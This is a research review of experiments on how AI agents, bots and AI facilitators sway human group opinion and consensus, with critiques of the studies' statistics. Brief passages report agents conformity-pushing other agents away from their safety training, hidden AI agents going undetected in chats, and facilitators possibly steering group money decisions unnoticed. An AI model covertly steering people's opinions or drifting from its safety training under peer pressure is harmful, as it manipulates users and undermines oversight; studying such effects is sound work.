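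Every participant answered first without the bots and then with them, so there was no control group to measure how much answers would have changed through repetition alone. On the factual questions, random changes cannot explain the result. A person who guessed again at random among the five options would switch to the bots' answer 20 per cent of the time and abandon it 80 per cent of the time, for a score of −60 per cent. But the experimenters presented the first round as practice, paid participants mainly for correct answers in the second, and halved the time per question to ten seconds. Some participants may have tried harder when money was at stake, and if they corrected a mistake on a question the bots had right, the correction would count as conformity. The shorter time also gave people more reason to copy the bots.

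Drift is a bigger problem for the policy statements, because extreme answers tend to become milder the second time. The bots took a position towards the opposite side for some participants, where drift would look like conformity, and a more extreme position on the participant's own side for others, where drift would look like resistance. The two conditions did not differ significantly, which suggests that drift does not explain the whole effect. With so few participants, though, it could still explain part of it.

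Participants who had done worse on the quiz alone conformed more, as expected if they treated the bots' agreement as evidence. The policy result is harder to explain this way, because those statements had no correct answer. It suggests some social pressure, even from bots that could neither approve nor disapprove. The factual figure is not comparable with Asch's 36.8 per cent, because his students could see the right answer and he counted conformity differently.

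### Agents that argue

Lee and Lee let the agents give reasons. Their 127 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States each discussed one value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in a group chat for four rounds. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 at the start and after each round.

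The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the second, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third also began with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. The table gives average changes from the starting point over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model.

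| Question | Agents | Size of opinion change | Movement against first opinion | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | All opposed | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| Factual | One opposed | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Factual | Opposition grew | 18 | 3 | 20 |
| Value | All opposed | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Value | One opposed | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Value | Opposition grew | 11 | −5 | 9 |

On value questions, opinions changed little, and the number of opposing agents made no significant difference. On factual questions, unanimous opposition produced the largest changes. But the size of a change does not show whether people moved towards the agents' view. Someone who starts at +10 and changes by 30 points could end at −20, persuaded by the agents, or at +40, more convinced than before.

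The evidence that people yield to a majority of agents is much weaker when the direction of their opinion changes is considered. A unanimous majority seems to have made people reconsider without reliably persuading them. People moved about as far against their first opinion when one agent opposed them as when all three did, and the direction of change did not differ significantly between conditions for either kind of question. When all three agents opposed them on a factual claim, 10 of the 41 participants moved only towards the agents' view, 7 moved only away from it, and 24 moved in both directions. Of these 41 participants, 46 per cent switched sides at least once, compared with 26 per cent of those opposed by one agent, but this difference could be due to chance.

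The design also provides an unplanned check on how much the groups differed by chance. For the first two rounds, people with one opponent and people whose opposition would later grow had the same arrangement of agents. Yet on factual claims, the modelled average movement away from their first opinion after one round was about 12 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. This gap is almost as large as the average movement under unanimous opposition, so differences of several points between conditions deserve little weight.

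Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, say the experiment shows that a majority inflates confidence, but they base this on the size of the changes in confidence, counting falls as well as rises. The rise in confidence was not significantly larger under unanimous opposition than in either of the other conditions. The only significant difference was at the end of the factual discussions, when people who had watched the opposition grow had gained more confidence than people with a single opponent.

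The study had no chat without agents, so some of the change in people's answers may come from answering the same question five times. The agents also gave arguments, and half of the factual claims discussed were false. If agents corrected someone who thought koalas were bears, that person had a good reason to change their mind regardless of the number of agents.

### One, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, varied the number of agents while keeping the arguments the same. Each of 94 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five openly labelled agents. A single agent presented all the arguments, while groups of three or five took turns presenting them. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

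When the agents disagreed, participants facing three of them moved 0.51 points towards them on a six-point scale, while those facing one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. But when the agents agreed with the participants, participants' opinions became more extreme, by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants resisted five opposing agents because they felt their freedom to decide was threatened, and that they had no such reason to resist agents who agreed with them.

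This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the groups had only about 30 people each. The shift towards three agents was also significant for only one of the two topics. Participants with five agents were on average almost seven years younger than the others, and in this group younger people tended to report more pressure to agree. Age may explain some of the extra pressure that the five-agent group felt.

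That pressure seems to have been social. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Two others said they felt like outsiders when the host, another agent that led the discussion, pointed out that the other agents all agreed. The host's remark is therefore part of what the experiment tested, and agents without a host might exert less pressure.

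In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) examined whether larger panels of AI advisers improve decisions. They recruited 348 people in Japan to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. Each participant judged 50 cases, answering each one before and after seeing the advice. The advisers were small statistical models, each right in 70 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o put their reasoning into words.

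On the income and dating tasks, people with three advisers made more accurate final predictions than people with one (73.7 against 70.6 per cent for income, and medians of 68 against 64 per cent for dating). Three advisers did not significantly improve predictions about reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task. People with larger panels did not switch to the advisers' majority significantly more often. How far the advisers agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel changed their answer to match it.

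| Prediction | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter reduced switching, as in Asch's experiments, though not significantly for income. However, Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign dissent at random. It arose when the models disagreed, which probably happened more often in difficult cases. Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible. But when people had first predicted income correctly and at least two of their three advisers then got it wrong, they kept 60 per cent of their correct answers if one adviser dissented and only 21 per cent if none did.

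### When agreement adds no evidence

In the earlier example of five accounts, agreement was strong evidence only if the judgments behind it were independent. Agents built on the same model may be only partly independent, because they have learned from the same data and can make the same errors. Suppose each agent is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question. On a share s of questions, all n agents simply repeat one answer, and on the rest they judge independently. The chance that a unanimous answer is right is then

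[s·p + (1 − s)·pⁿ] / [s + (1 − s)·(pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)].

The table gives the result for agents that are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Share of questions on which the agents answer as one | Three agents unanimous | Five agents unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 99% |
| 25% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

If the agents all give a single shared answer even a quarter of the time, five agents agreeing is slightly weaker evidence than three agreeing. Five independent judges rarely all agree, so five agents who do are more likely than three to be repeating a shared answer.

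In Heidelberg and in Lee and Lee's chats, the researchers decided in advance which side the agents would take, so the agents' agreement was not evidence for that side. Some participants suspected this, and one told Lee and Lee that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted". Others said that it made settling on an answer easier.

The evidence on how people usually interpret such agreement is contradictory. Song and colleagues found that participants felt more pressure with several agents but did not report more informational influence, and concluded that people see the agents' agreement as mere repetition. But one of their questions about informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had given in to pressure could also answer yes. The study also used topics on which people may care more about their values than about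 being correct.

Tsuchiya and Baba call their results a counterexample. In some of their groups, people who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves switched to the majority more often, and one participant wrote that the majority "seemed more correct". However, only 5 of the 24 correlations they calculated between switching and either perceived intelligence or pressure were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. The difference between factual and value questions is better evidence. In Heidelberg, people conformed much more on factual questions, and in Lee and Lee's chats, opinions also changed more on factual questions. This fits the idea that people use others' answers to get the facts right, though they may also hold their values more firmly than their guesses about facts.

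An experiment could separate mistaken trust in the agents' independence from social pressure by varying each. Participants would answer factual questions for money after reading five agents' answers and reasons. The researchers would tell half the participants that the agents were copies of one model, and the other half that they were models from different companies, trained on different data. Everyone would see the same answers and reasons, on questions where both sets of agents actually agree. Within each half, some participants would answer privately and others in front of the agents, which could comment on their answers. Another group would read the reasons without attribution to any agents.

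If people understand that agreement among copies is weaker evidence than agreement among different models, they should follow the copies less. If they follow the copies just as much, even in private, and more than the reasons alone would lead them to, they are mistaking repetition for independent evidence. If social pressure also affects them, they should conform more in front of the agents than in private. Because each participant would be the only person in the chat, about 350 people across the four groups with agents would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations due to either factor.

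### Recognising an agent

People can discount an opinion for coming from an AI agent only if they know that it does. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested whether people notice AI agents without being told about them. They put 786 people into live text chats of three, in which none, one or two members were AI agents. The groups spent ten minutes ranking survival equipment, discussing a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or inventing a film plot. Every member, human or AI, had an ordinary first name, and nobody told the participants that some members might be AI.

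Afterwards, participants judged whether each of the others was human or AI, or said that they were not sure. They identified 31.7 per cent of the AI agents as AI, but also 27.6 per cent of the humans. The usual measure of how well people tell two things apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 means that people can't tell the difference at all. Here d′ was 0.117, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Even at the upper end, people who misjudged 28 per cent of humans would recognise only about 37 per cent of the agents.

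A statistical model using word choice and timing identified the agent in 95.3 per cent of groups with two humans and one AI, compared with the third expected from guessing. Compared with the humans, the agents used fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone. Participants tended to suspect members who replied quickly, although the agents were not reliably faster than the humans. The model was trained on chats with agents that followed similar instructions, so it might be less accurate with agents that have a different style.

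Participants learned that others in the chat might have been AI only when the researchers asked them about it afterwards, too late to look for clues. People who expect agents might be better at spotting them. The result therefore applies most strongly to groups with no reason to be suspicious, which is the situation that most concerns people who fear manufactured consensus.

Yan and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden agents changed anyone's opinion, but other experiments suggest that such agents can change how a group works. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an agent that kept disagreeing lowered the quality of the discussion and members' psychological safety (their sense that they could speak up without being punished), while a supportive agent raised the quality of the discussion. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025),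 hidden agents that kept disagreeing also made members feel less safe and less satisfied, without making their work more creative. A hidden majority might therefore keep people from speaking up even if it did not change their opinions.

Labels would help people recognise AI agents, but they do not remove the agents' influence. The Heidelberg participants conformed to bots that the instructions had clearly identified as bots, and in Song and colleagues' study, three labelled agents shifted opinions more than one did. People may not keep the label in mind, however. When the Heidelberg experimenters later asked participants to describe the others in their group, without mentioning bots again, 90 per cent did not refer to them as bots. This does not show that they had forgotten, since someone asked to describe a fellow player may not think to mention that it is a bot.

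*Social Conformity to Bots* suggests that the faces and nicknames made participants treat the bots as people, but the experiment did not test bots without these features. Tsuchiya and Baba compared three AI advisers with and without photographs, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant difference in how often participants switched to the majority or in how accurate the participants were. A more human appearance may matter more in a conversation than in a series of predictions, but it does not seem necessary for a labelled panel to influence people.

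The Heidelberg experiment and the one by Song and colleagues show that labelled agents can still influence people. They do not show how much the label reduces that influence, because neither compared labelled agents with the same agents unlabelled. The ArgumentBot experiment, described later, includes both a labelled and an unlabelled version.

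## How the share of AI agents changes the consensus a group reaches

In most of the experiments on unanimous agents, each participant was the only human in the chat. In practice, AI agents will often join groups of several people, who also influence one another, and the agents may be a small minority or a majority. Experiments among people suggest that a minority can decide what a group agrees on if it is large enough and never gives way.

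### How a committed minority tips a group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly matched pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, yet every group soon settled on a single name. Confederates then began using a different name and kept to it.

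In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others were using it. One minority that failed had just one person fewer than a minority that succeeded in a matching group. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the tipping point in this game was probably between the two. Centola and colleagues do not expect the same figure to apply everywhere.

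A simple rule is enough to produce a tipping point. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, assume that people use the name they have seen most often in their recent meetings, and this correctly predicts about 80 per cent of the participants' choices. Suppose that people remember only their last three meetings. If a share b of the group uses the new name, the chance that at least two of three random partners used it is

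3b² − 2b³.

At first only the committed minority uses the new name. If that minority makes up 10 per cent of the group, 3 per cent of the others switch after three meetings. This slightly raises the share of the group using the new name, so a few more switch after the next three meetings.

| Meetings per person | Others using the new name, 10% committed | Others using the new name, 15% committed |
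|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 12 | 6% | 18% |
| 24 | 7% | 38% |
| 36 | 7% | 83% |

When 10 per cent of the group is committed to the new name, it stops spreading because as many people go back to the old name as take up the new one. With 15 per cent, each gain leads to a bigger one. The tipping point in this example is one ninth, or about 11 per cent. It rises when people have longer memories, because a chance run of meetings with the minority then has less influence. Centola and colleagues calculate that it is 24.2 per cent for a memory of twelve meetings, which fits the participants well, and about 40 per cent for a memory of 100 meetings.

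### Three, eight, twelve or eighteen agents in a group of 24

The confederates followed a script, but AI agents usually adapt to what others write. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, released by Lin Chen and colleagues in September 2026, reports an experiment with agents that could adapt. Each session had 24 members, of whom 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 were agents. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random, and both partners saw the same abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. The score also determined their pay. The human members came from Chinese universities. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

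Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the similarity in meaning between two members' final descriptions, averaged over all pairs. A score of 1 would mean identical descriptions, and the all-human group scored 0.695. Compared with that score, agreement was 8.0 per cent higher with 3 agents (12.5 per cent of members), 23.1 per cent lower with 8 (a third) and 14.5 per cent lower with 12 (half). With 18 agents (75 per cent), it recovered to 0.725.

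The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. The final descriptions in the group with 3 agents contained words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those in the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description compared the figure to something real, the average was 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18. With 8 or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' opening descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's. With 3 agents the opposite seemed to happen, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135).

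According to Chen and colleagues, when agents made up a third of the group, they also contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words, after adjusting for group size. On this measure, 50 per cent would mean equal contributions per head, so each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person.

People seem to have gone along with the agents' descriptions without much liking them. The 6 people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with its final description than the 21 people in the group with 3 agents did with theirs (p = 0.004). Yet these 6 were more likely to adopt a sentence if it seemed to come from an AI, the opposite of the reluctance mentioned earlier. Six people are too few to establish this reversal, and people may also have guessed that a sentence came from an AI because they disliked it.

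### Why the agents had so much influence

All the agents ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than people's. Suppose 8 agents all start by describing the figure as a square with triangles around it, while 16 people name 16 different animals. Each person would hear the agents' description from about one partner in three and any particular animal from at most one in 23. The agents are a minority, but their description is already the most common. They also have an easier task than Centola's confederates, who had to displace a name that everyone was using.

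The agents' descriptions were also more stable than people's. Chen and colleagues measured adoption (how far members moved towards their partner's wording) and persistence (how far they kept their own). In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more than the agents did. Both then adopted less and persisted more, as expected when a group starts to settle, but the change was much larger in people. Persistence rose by 0.143 among people and 0.059 among agents.

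To find out whether these habits mattered, the researchers ran three more sessions with 8 agents and 16 people. In one session, they told the agents to imitate their partners more, and in another, to keep their own wording. In the third, they used a smaller model from the same family. They then divided the agents' influence on ideas, such as whether the figure is an animal or a set of triangles, by their influence on individual words. A ratio above 1 means the agents influenced ideas more.

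| Agents (a third of the group) | Agreement | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| More adaptable | No significant change | 0.34 |
| More stubborn | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents shaped the ideas more but left the group more divided. Centola's stubborn confederates, by contrast, won over nearly everyone when they made up a similar share of the group. This is possibly because Centola's task required people to match names exactly, whereas in the task with AI agents, two sentences that partly matched still earned something, so people had less need to give up their own description.

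Chen and colleagues think the smaller model had less influence because it could not keep its descriptions consistent, which left people free to converge among themselves. That can't be the whole explanation. More than half of the pairs in the agreement score included an agent, so for the average to reach 0.725, the smaller model's descriptions must also have been fairly close to those of other members.

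### One group in each condition

The head counts show that each condition had only one group. The five main conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, who with 0, 3, 8, 12 and 18 agents respectively made up one session of 24 per condition. The three extra sessions had 16 people each, which brings the total to the full 127 participants.

Chen and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less for the rise with 3 agents and for both falls. But these tests rely on the variation among members of a single group, who had influenced one another for 40 rounds. Measuring how much the scores vary by chance would require more groups of the same kind.

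Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of identical groups had a standard deviation of 0.08. Two such groups would differ by at least as much as the rise with 3 agents about 60 per cent of the time, and by at least as much as the fall with 8 agents about 15 per cent of the time. Neither result would then be statistically significant.

The fall is nevertheless more credible than the rise, because it partly recurred in the extra sessions, where agreement was also low with both the more adaptable and the more stubborn agents. The four groups in which the larger model supplied a third or half of the members therefore had the four lowest scores of the eight. If the agents made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70. This is reasonable evidence of a fall, although nobody chose the comparison before seeing the scores. The evidence for the rise comes from comparing one group with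 3 agents and one with none.

The recovery with 18 agents is weak evidence for a different reason. A group of 24 contains 276 pairs, and with 18 agents, 153 of those pairs are two agents and only 15 are two people. The score therefore mostly measures agreement among the agents, which was high from the start. Suppose two people always end with a similarity of 0.7, two agents with 0.9, and a person and an agent with 0.4, regardless of how many agents there are.

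| Agents in the group | Reported agreement | Agreement if the share of agents changed nobody's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.534 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.725 | 0.69 |

These made-up similarities reproduce the fall and most of the recovery, so the average alone does not show that people or agents behave differently once the share of agents passes some threshold. The content of the descriptions is better evidence that the agents prevailed when they made up 75 per cent of the group, but it comes from one group of each kind describing a single figure. Another group with 3 agents might not have thought of a rabbit.

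### Does naming a shape tell us about political opinion?

People who are paid to match their partners when naming a face or describing a figure have almost no reason to resist, because they have no stake in which wording the group adopts. In a political discussion, people aren't paid to agree, they often arrive with firm views, and they may lose the respect of their own side if they agree with an opponent.

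Centola and colleagues examined part of this problem by letting people in their model prefer one option. When people valued the established convention twice as much as the alternative, a committed minority could still overturn it, though it had to be somewhat larger. When they valued the alternative twice as much, less than 10 per cent was enough. But the model still rewards people only for matching their partners, so it can't represent someone who would rather disagree than give in.

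The naming results probably apply best to the language of a political discussion. For example, a group needs a term for people who cross a border without permission, and members may adopt one from frequent speakers without changing their view of immigration. Agents that all favour the same term could spread it, as Chen's agents spread "triangle". The term might later affect opinions, but neither experiment tested this.

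*Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 37 games for up to six players, with 97 active participants from one American university. Ten games had only people, ten had only agents, and seventeen had places for three people and three agents. Players spent an hour in private one-to-one text chats, debating which of four diets best combined nutrition with concern for the climate. They earned one point for each person they persuaded and three for ending up with the most popular opinion. The researchers revealed only afterwards that some players were agents.

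People changed their opinion after 4 of 134 completed conversations with an agent (3 per cent), compared with 39 of 295 with another person (13 per cent). The agents changed theirs after 43 of the 134 conversations with people (32 per cent). So although agents filled half the places, they changed their opinion in these conversations far more often than people did. In the group with 12 agents in Chen's experiment, by contrast, people moved further than the agents did.

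The agents' instructions explain some of this. The researchers told each agent how many players shared its opinion and asked it to persuade its partner or end up in the majority. They also gave the agents different favourite diets and degrees of stubbornness, so the agents had no shared starting position to pull people towards. This fits Chen's explanation of why agents become influential, though the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. The agents, which ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, were also clumsy by current standards, and some replied to themselves or stopped mid-conversation. Newer models might persuade more people.

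Agents that rarely persuade anyone can still change which opinion a group settles on. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) report, in the supplement to an earlier version of *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, that the omnivorous diet was the most popular in all-human games, the vegan diet in all-agent games, and the pescatarian and vegetarian diets in mixed games. In the ten mixed games with full attendance, 21 of the 30 people and 19 of the 30 agents ended up supporting the most popular opinion. The agents changed their opinions readily, which may have helped to build majorities around compromises. But the researchers had assigned the agents' first opinions, which could have shifted the result without any persuasion.

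### The mixed network that ended least polarised

In a May 2026 pilot, a network that was half human and half AI ended with the least disagreement. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, filled a five-by-five grid with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the statement there and those next to it, chose the one they thought the group would be most likely to agree with, and rewrote it. The AI agents ran on Grok 4 Fast.

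Gaubert and colleagues coded each statement as 1 (yes), 0 (neutral or both sides) or −1 (no), and measured polarisation as the variance of these codes. Final polarisation was 0.20 in the mixed network, an average of 0.36 in the all-agent networks and 0.45 in the all-human one. They suggest that the agents might have bridged opposing views. However, polarisation fell in the mixed network partly because statements denying the claim had disappeared.

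The researchers ran the mixed and all-human networks only once each, but they ran the all-agent network 21 times, which shows how much results can vary by chance. The reported confidence interval for the average of those runs, 0.22 to 0.49, implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between individual networks. The mixed and all-human networks differed by 0.25. If networks with people vary as much as the all-agent ones, a gap at least that large would appear between two identical networks more than half the time.

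The pilot also provides little evidence about whether anyone changed their mind, because each person took part in only one round. People judged what the group would accept rather than what they themselves believed. When the researchers asked agents for their own opinion instead, average polarisation in the all-agent networks rose from 0.36 to 0.57. Changing the wording of the question therefore shifted polarisation by almost as much as the apparent difference between groups of people alone and groups of people with agents.

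### How agents respond to a majority

Whether agents join people's consensus or form their own depends partly on how they respond to one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in groups made up only of agents. Each agent started with one of two opinions, neither better than the other. One at a time, randomly chosen agents saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again, without being told to agree.

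The researchers describe the balance of opinion as m, the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models they tested, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 60 per cent of agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. At β = 0.5, the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 55 per cent, so the majority tends to shrink. At β = 3, the probability is 77 per cent and the majority grows. The dividing line is β = 1, but complete agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents.

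In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew, so each model had a maximum group size for reliable agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Human discussion groups are usually much smaller, so capable agents in them could easily follow a majority. If agents respond to people as they do to each other, a few agents should join the human majority, while a large number should reinforce each other's existing position. That would fit the results with 3 and 18 agents in Chen's experiment.

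A committed minority can also change the opinion of a group of agents. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes follow-up research in which a few stubborn agents turned a simulated population towards an opinion that conflicted with the models' safety training. The others kept that opinion even after the researchers removed the stubborn agents.

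Testing one agent alone may not reveal how a group of them will behave. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents playing a naming game agreed on words that a single agent was unlikely to choose. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) varied the number of agents in such a game. According to City St George's, the senior researcher's university in London, the group size at which the agents' behaviour changes depends on the model and the decision.

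Current models also yield to majorities that disagree with them, but mostly when the disagreement is small. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a gap in a sentence, then told each model that other participants had all chosen a word it favoured less. When ten others chose a word that the model sometimes used itself, it picked that word 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for a word it had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The effect grew with the number of others up to about five, then levelled off. If this also holds when agents describe a figure, those that first describe it as triangles will readily switch to squares but seldom to rabbits.

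Agents may also follow other agents more readily than they follow people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 freely available models the same wrong answer from seven others. The models switched to that answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the prompt did not say who the others were, and 17.4 per cent of the time when it described them as AI assistants like the model itself. When it described them as people, the rate was 11.8 per cent, which was not significantly different from 13.3 per cent. Telling the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unidentified others to 6.7 per cent.

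A single ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's students but did not reliably do so in the models. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct answer from another member of that group made almost no difference, and a correct answer from an outsider was followed by more conformity (21.4 per cent, against 16.7 per cent without an ally). A person who contradicts a bloc of agents might therefore fail to persuade any of them. But the other participants in these tests existed only as answers in a prompt, whereas a real dissenter could explain why the agents were wrong.

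### What is known about thresholds

The only threshold tested in repeated groups of people comes from Centola's naming game, where it was between 21 and 25 per cent for confederates who never yielded. Nobody has established a comparable threshold for AI agents in human groups. Chen's results suggest that agents start to lead when they make up somewhere between an eighth and a third of the group, but that range comes from one figure, one family of models and one group at each share. In Flamino's games, agents with varied opinions and instructions to seek the majority did not lead even when they were half the players.

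A replication would need many groups at each share of agents, several figures and several models, and it should report agreement between people separately from agreement between agents. It should also include groups in which human confederates start from the agents' description and change it as little as the agents do. If the confederates have the same effect as the agents, the effect comes from a shared and stable starting point, which people can also organise. If the agents have more influence, something else about their writing must explain the difference.

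With the standard deviation of 0.08 assumed earlier, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one with 8 agents would require about six groups in each condition, or around 240 people in all. Detecting the rise with 3 agents would require about 33 groups in each condition, or nearly 1,500 people in all. In a study of political opinion, the groups would have to discuss a question on which members already disagree, without being paid for matching, and members would have to rate their views privately before and afterwards.

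## Does AI assistance change the outcome or only how the discussion feels?

The AI agents in the experiments on majorities and committed minorities usually took a side. An AI facilitator or writing assistant doesn't, so people have less reason to be wary of it. A good one could draw out quiet members, supply missing arguments and help opponents understand each other. But it also selects which remarks to repeat and how to phrase them, so it could change a group's decision without anyone noticing. It could also make the discussion more pleasant without changing the decision.

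### Dividing money with an AI facilitator

The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues had 879 participants and measured agreement, decisions, participation and people's impressions in the same groups. In the larger study, 675 people were split into 225 groups of three. Each group held three five-minute chats, each about three different charities. One chat had no facilitator. In another, an AI facilitator summarised what members had said. In the third, a "principles-based" AI facilitator stepped in when it detected a problem, such as one member dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. The order was random. Both facilitators ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and were instructed not to introduce ideas of their own.

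The consensus score starts from Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average squared difference between members' shares for the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine shares, whichever charity they belong to. The score is 25 + 75α, with negative values set to 0.

| Percentage shares chosen by the three members | Largest gap on any charity | α | Score |
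|---|---|---|---|
| 60/20/20, 50/30/20, 40/30/30 | 20 points | 0.72 | 79 |
| 35/35/30, 35/30/35, 30/35/35 | 5 points | −0.33 | 0 |

The second group gets the lowest possible score even though its members nearly agree. They hardly distinguish between the charities, so even tiny differences count as strong disagreement. A facilitator could therefore raise a group's score by leading it towards one favourite charity, without bringing its members closer together. Parisi and colleagues also measured the standard deviation of members' allocations, which doesn't have this problem. It fell by 6.7 points without a facilitator, 7.2 with the summarising facilitator and 6.4 with the principles-based one, so facilitation had no clear benefit on this measure either.

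| Average per chat | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Consensus score afterwards | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| "Felt heard" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

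Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly. The reported standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 3.2 points for the summarising facilitator's advantage. At least half of the groups without a facilitator finished with a perfect score, which left little room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence about groups in serious conflict.

Participants nevertheless preferred facilitated chats. Those who did often wrote that the facilitator had made the discussion inclusive, although people took part no more equally with a facilitator than without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The evidence for it is weak, because it comes from people explaining why they had liked a facilitator, and the ratings that everyone gave straight after each chat show no increase in feeling heard.

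The preference for facilitation may also be weaker than it looks. Two of the three chats had a facilitator, so people choosing a favourite at random would pick a facilitated one two times in three. The researchers counted 239 comments in which participants said they preferred the unfacilitated chat because their group's agreement was high. If each comment came from a different person, more than a third of the participants preferred having no facilitator. The preference for facilitation was stronger among people who cared more about how the money was divided.

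The smaller study compared three AI models in 68 groups, all of which had a facilitator. Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per chat, while the three people together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote even more. Participants preferred both to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much and left people slightly more room to talk. Training facilitators on what users say they like may therefore produce ones that talk too much.

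### Did the facilitators steer the money?

The most worrying result is that the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in chats with the principles-based facilitator than in chats with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. On a budget of $10,000, the fund would receive $550 and $380 less, respectively. The consensus score does not measure this difference, because a group that agrees on 30 per cent scores as well as one that agrees on 35.

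Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. In one chat from the smaller study, a member suggested 40 per cent for each of two animal charities and 20 for orphans' homes. Another member had given the orphans' homes nothing but was happy to change. The facilitator restated both proposals and later asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50, 50 and 0. By then the first member had also said that split would be fine, so the facilitator may have pushed the group towards it or merely described an agreement that was already forming.

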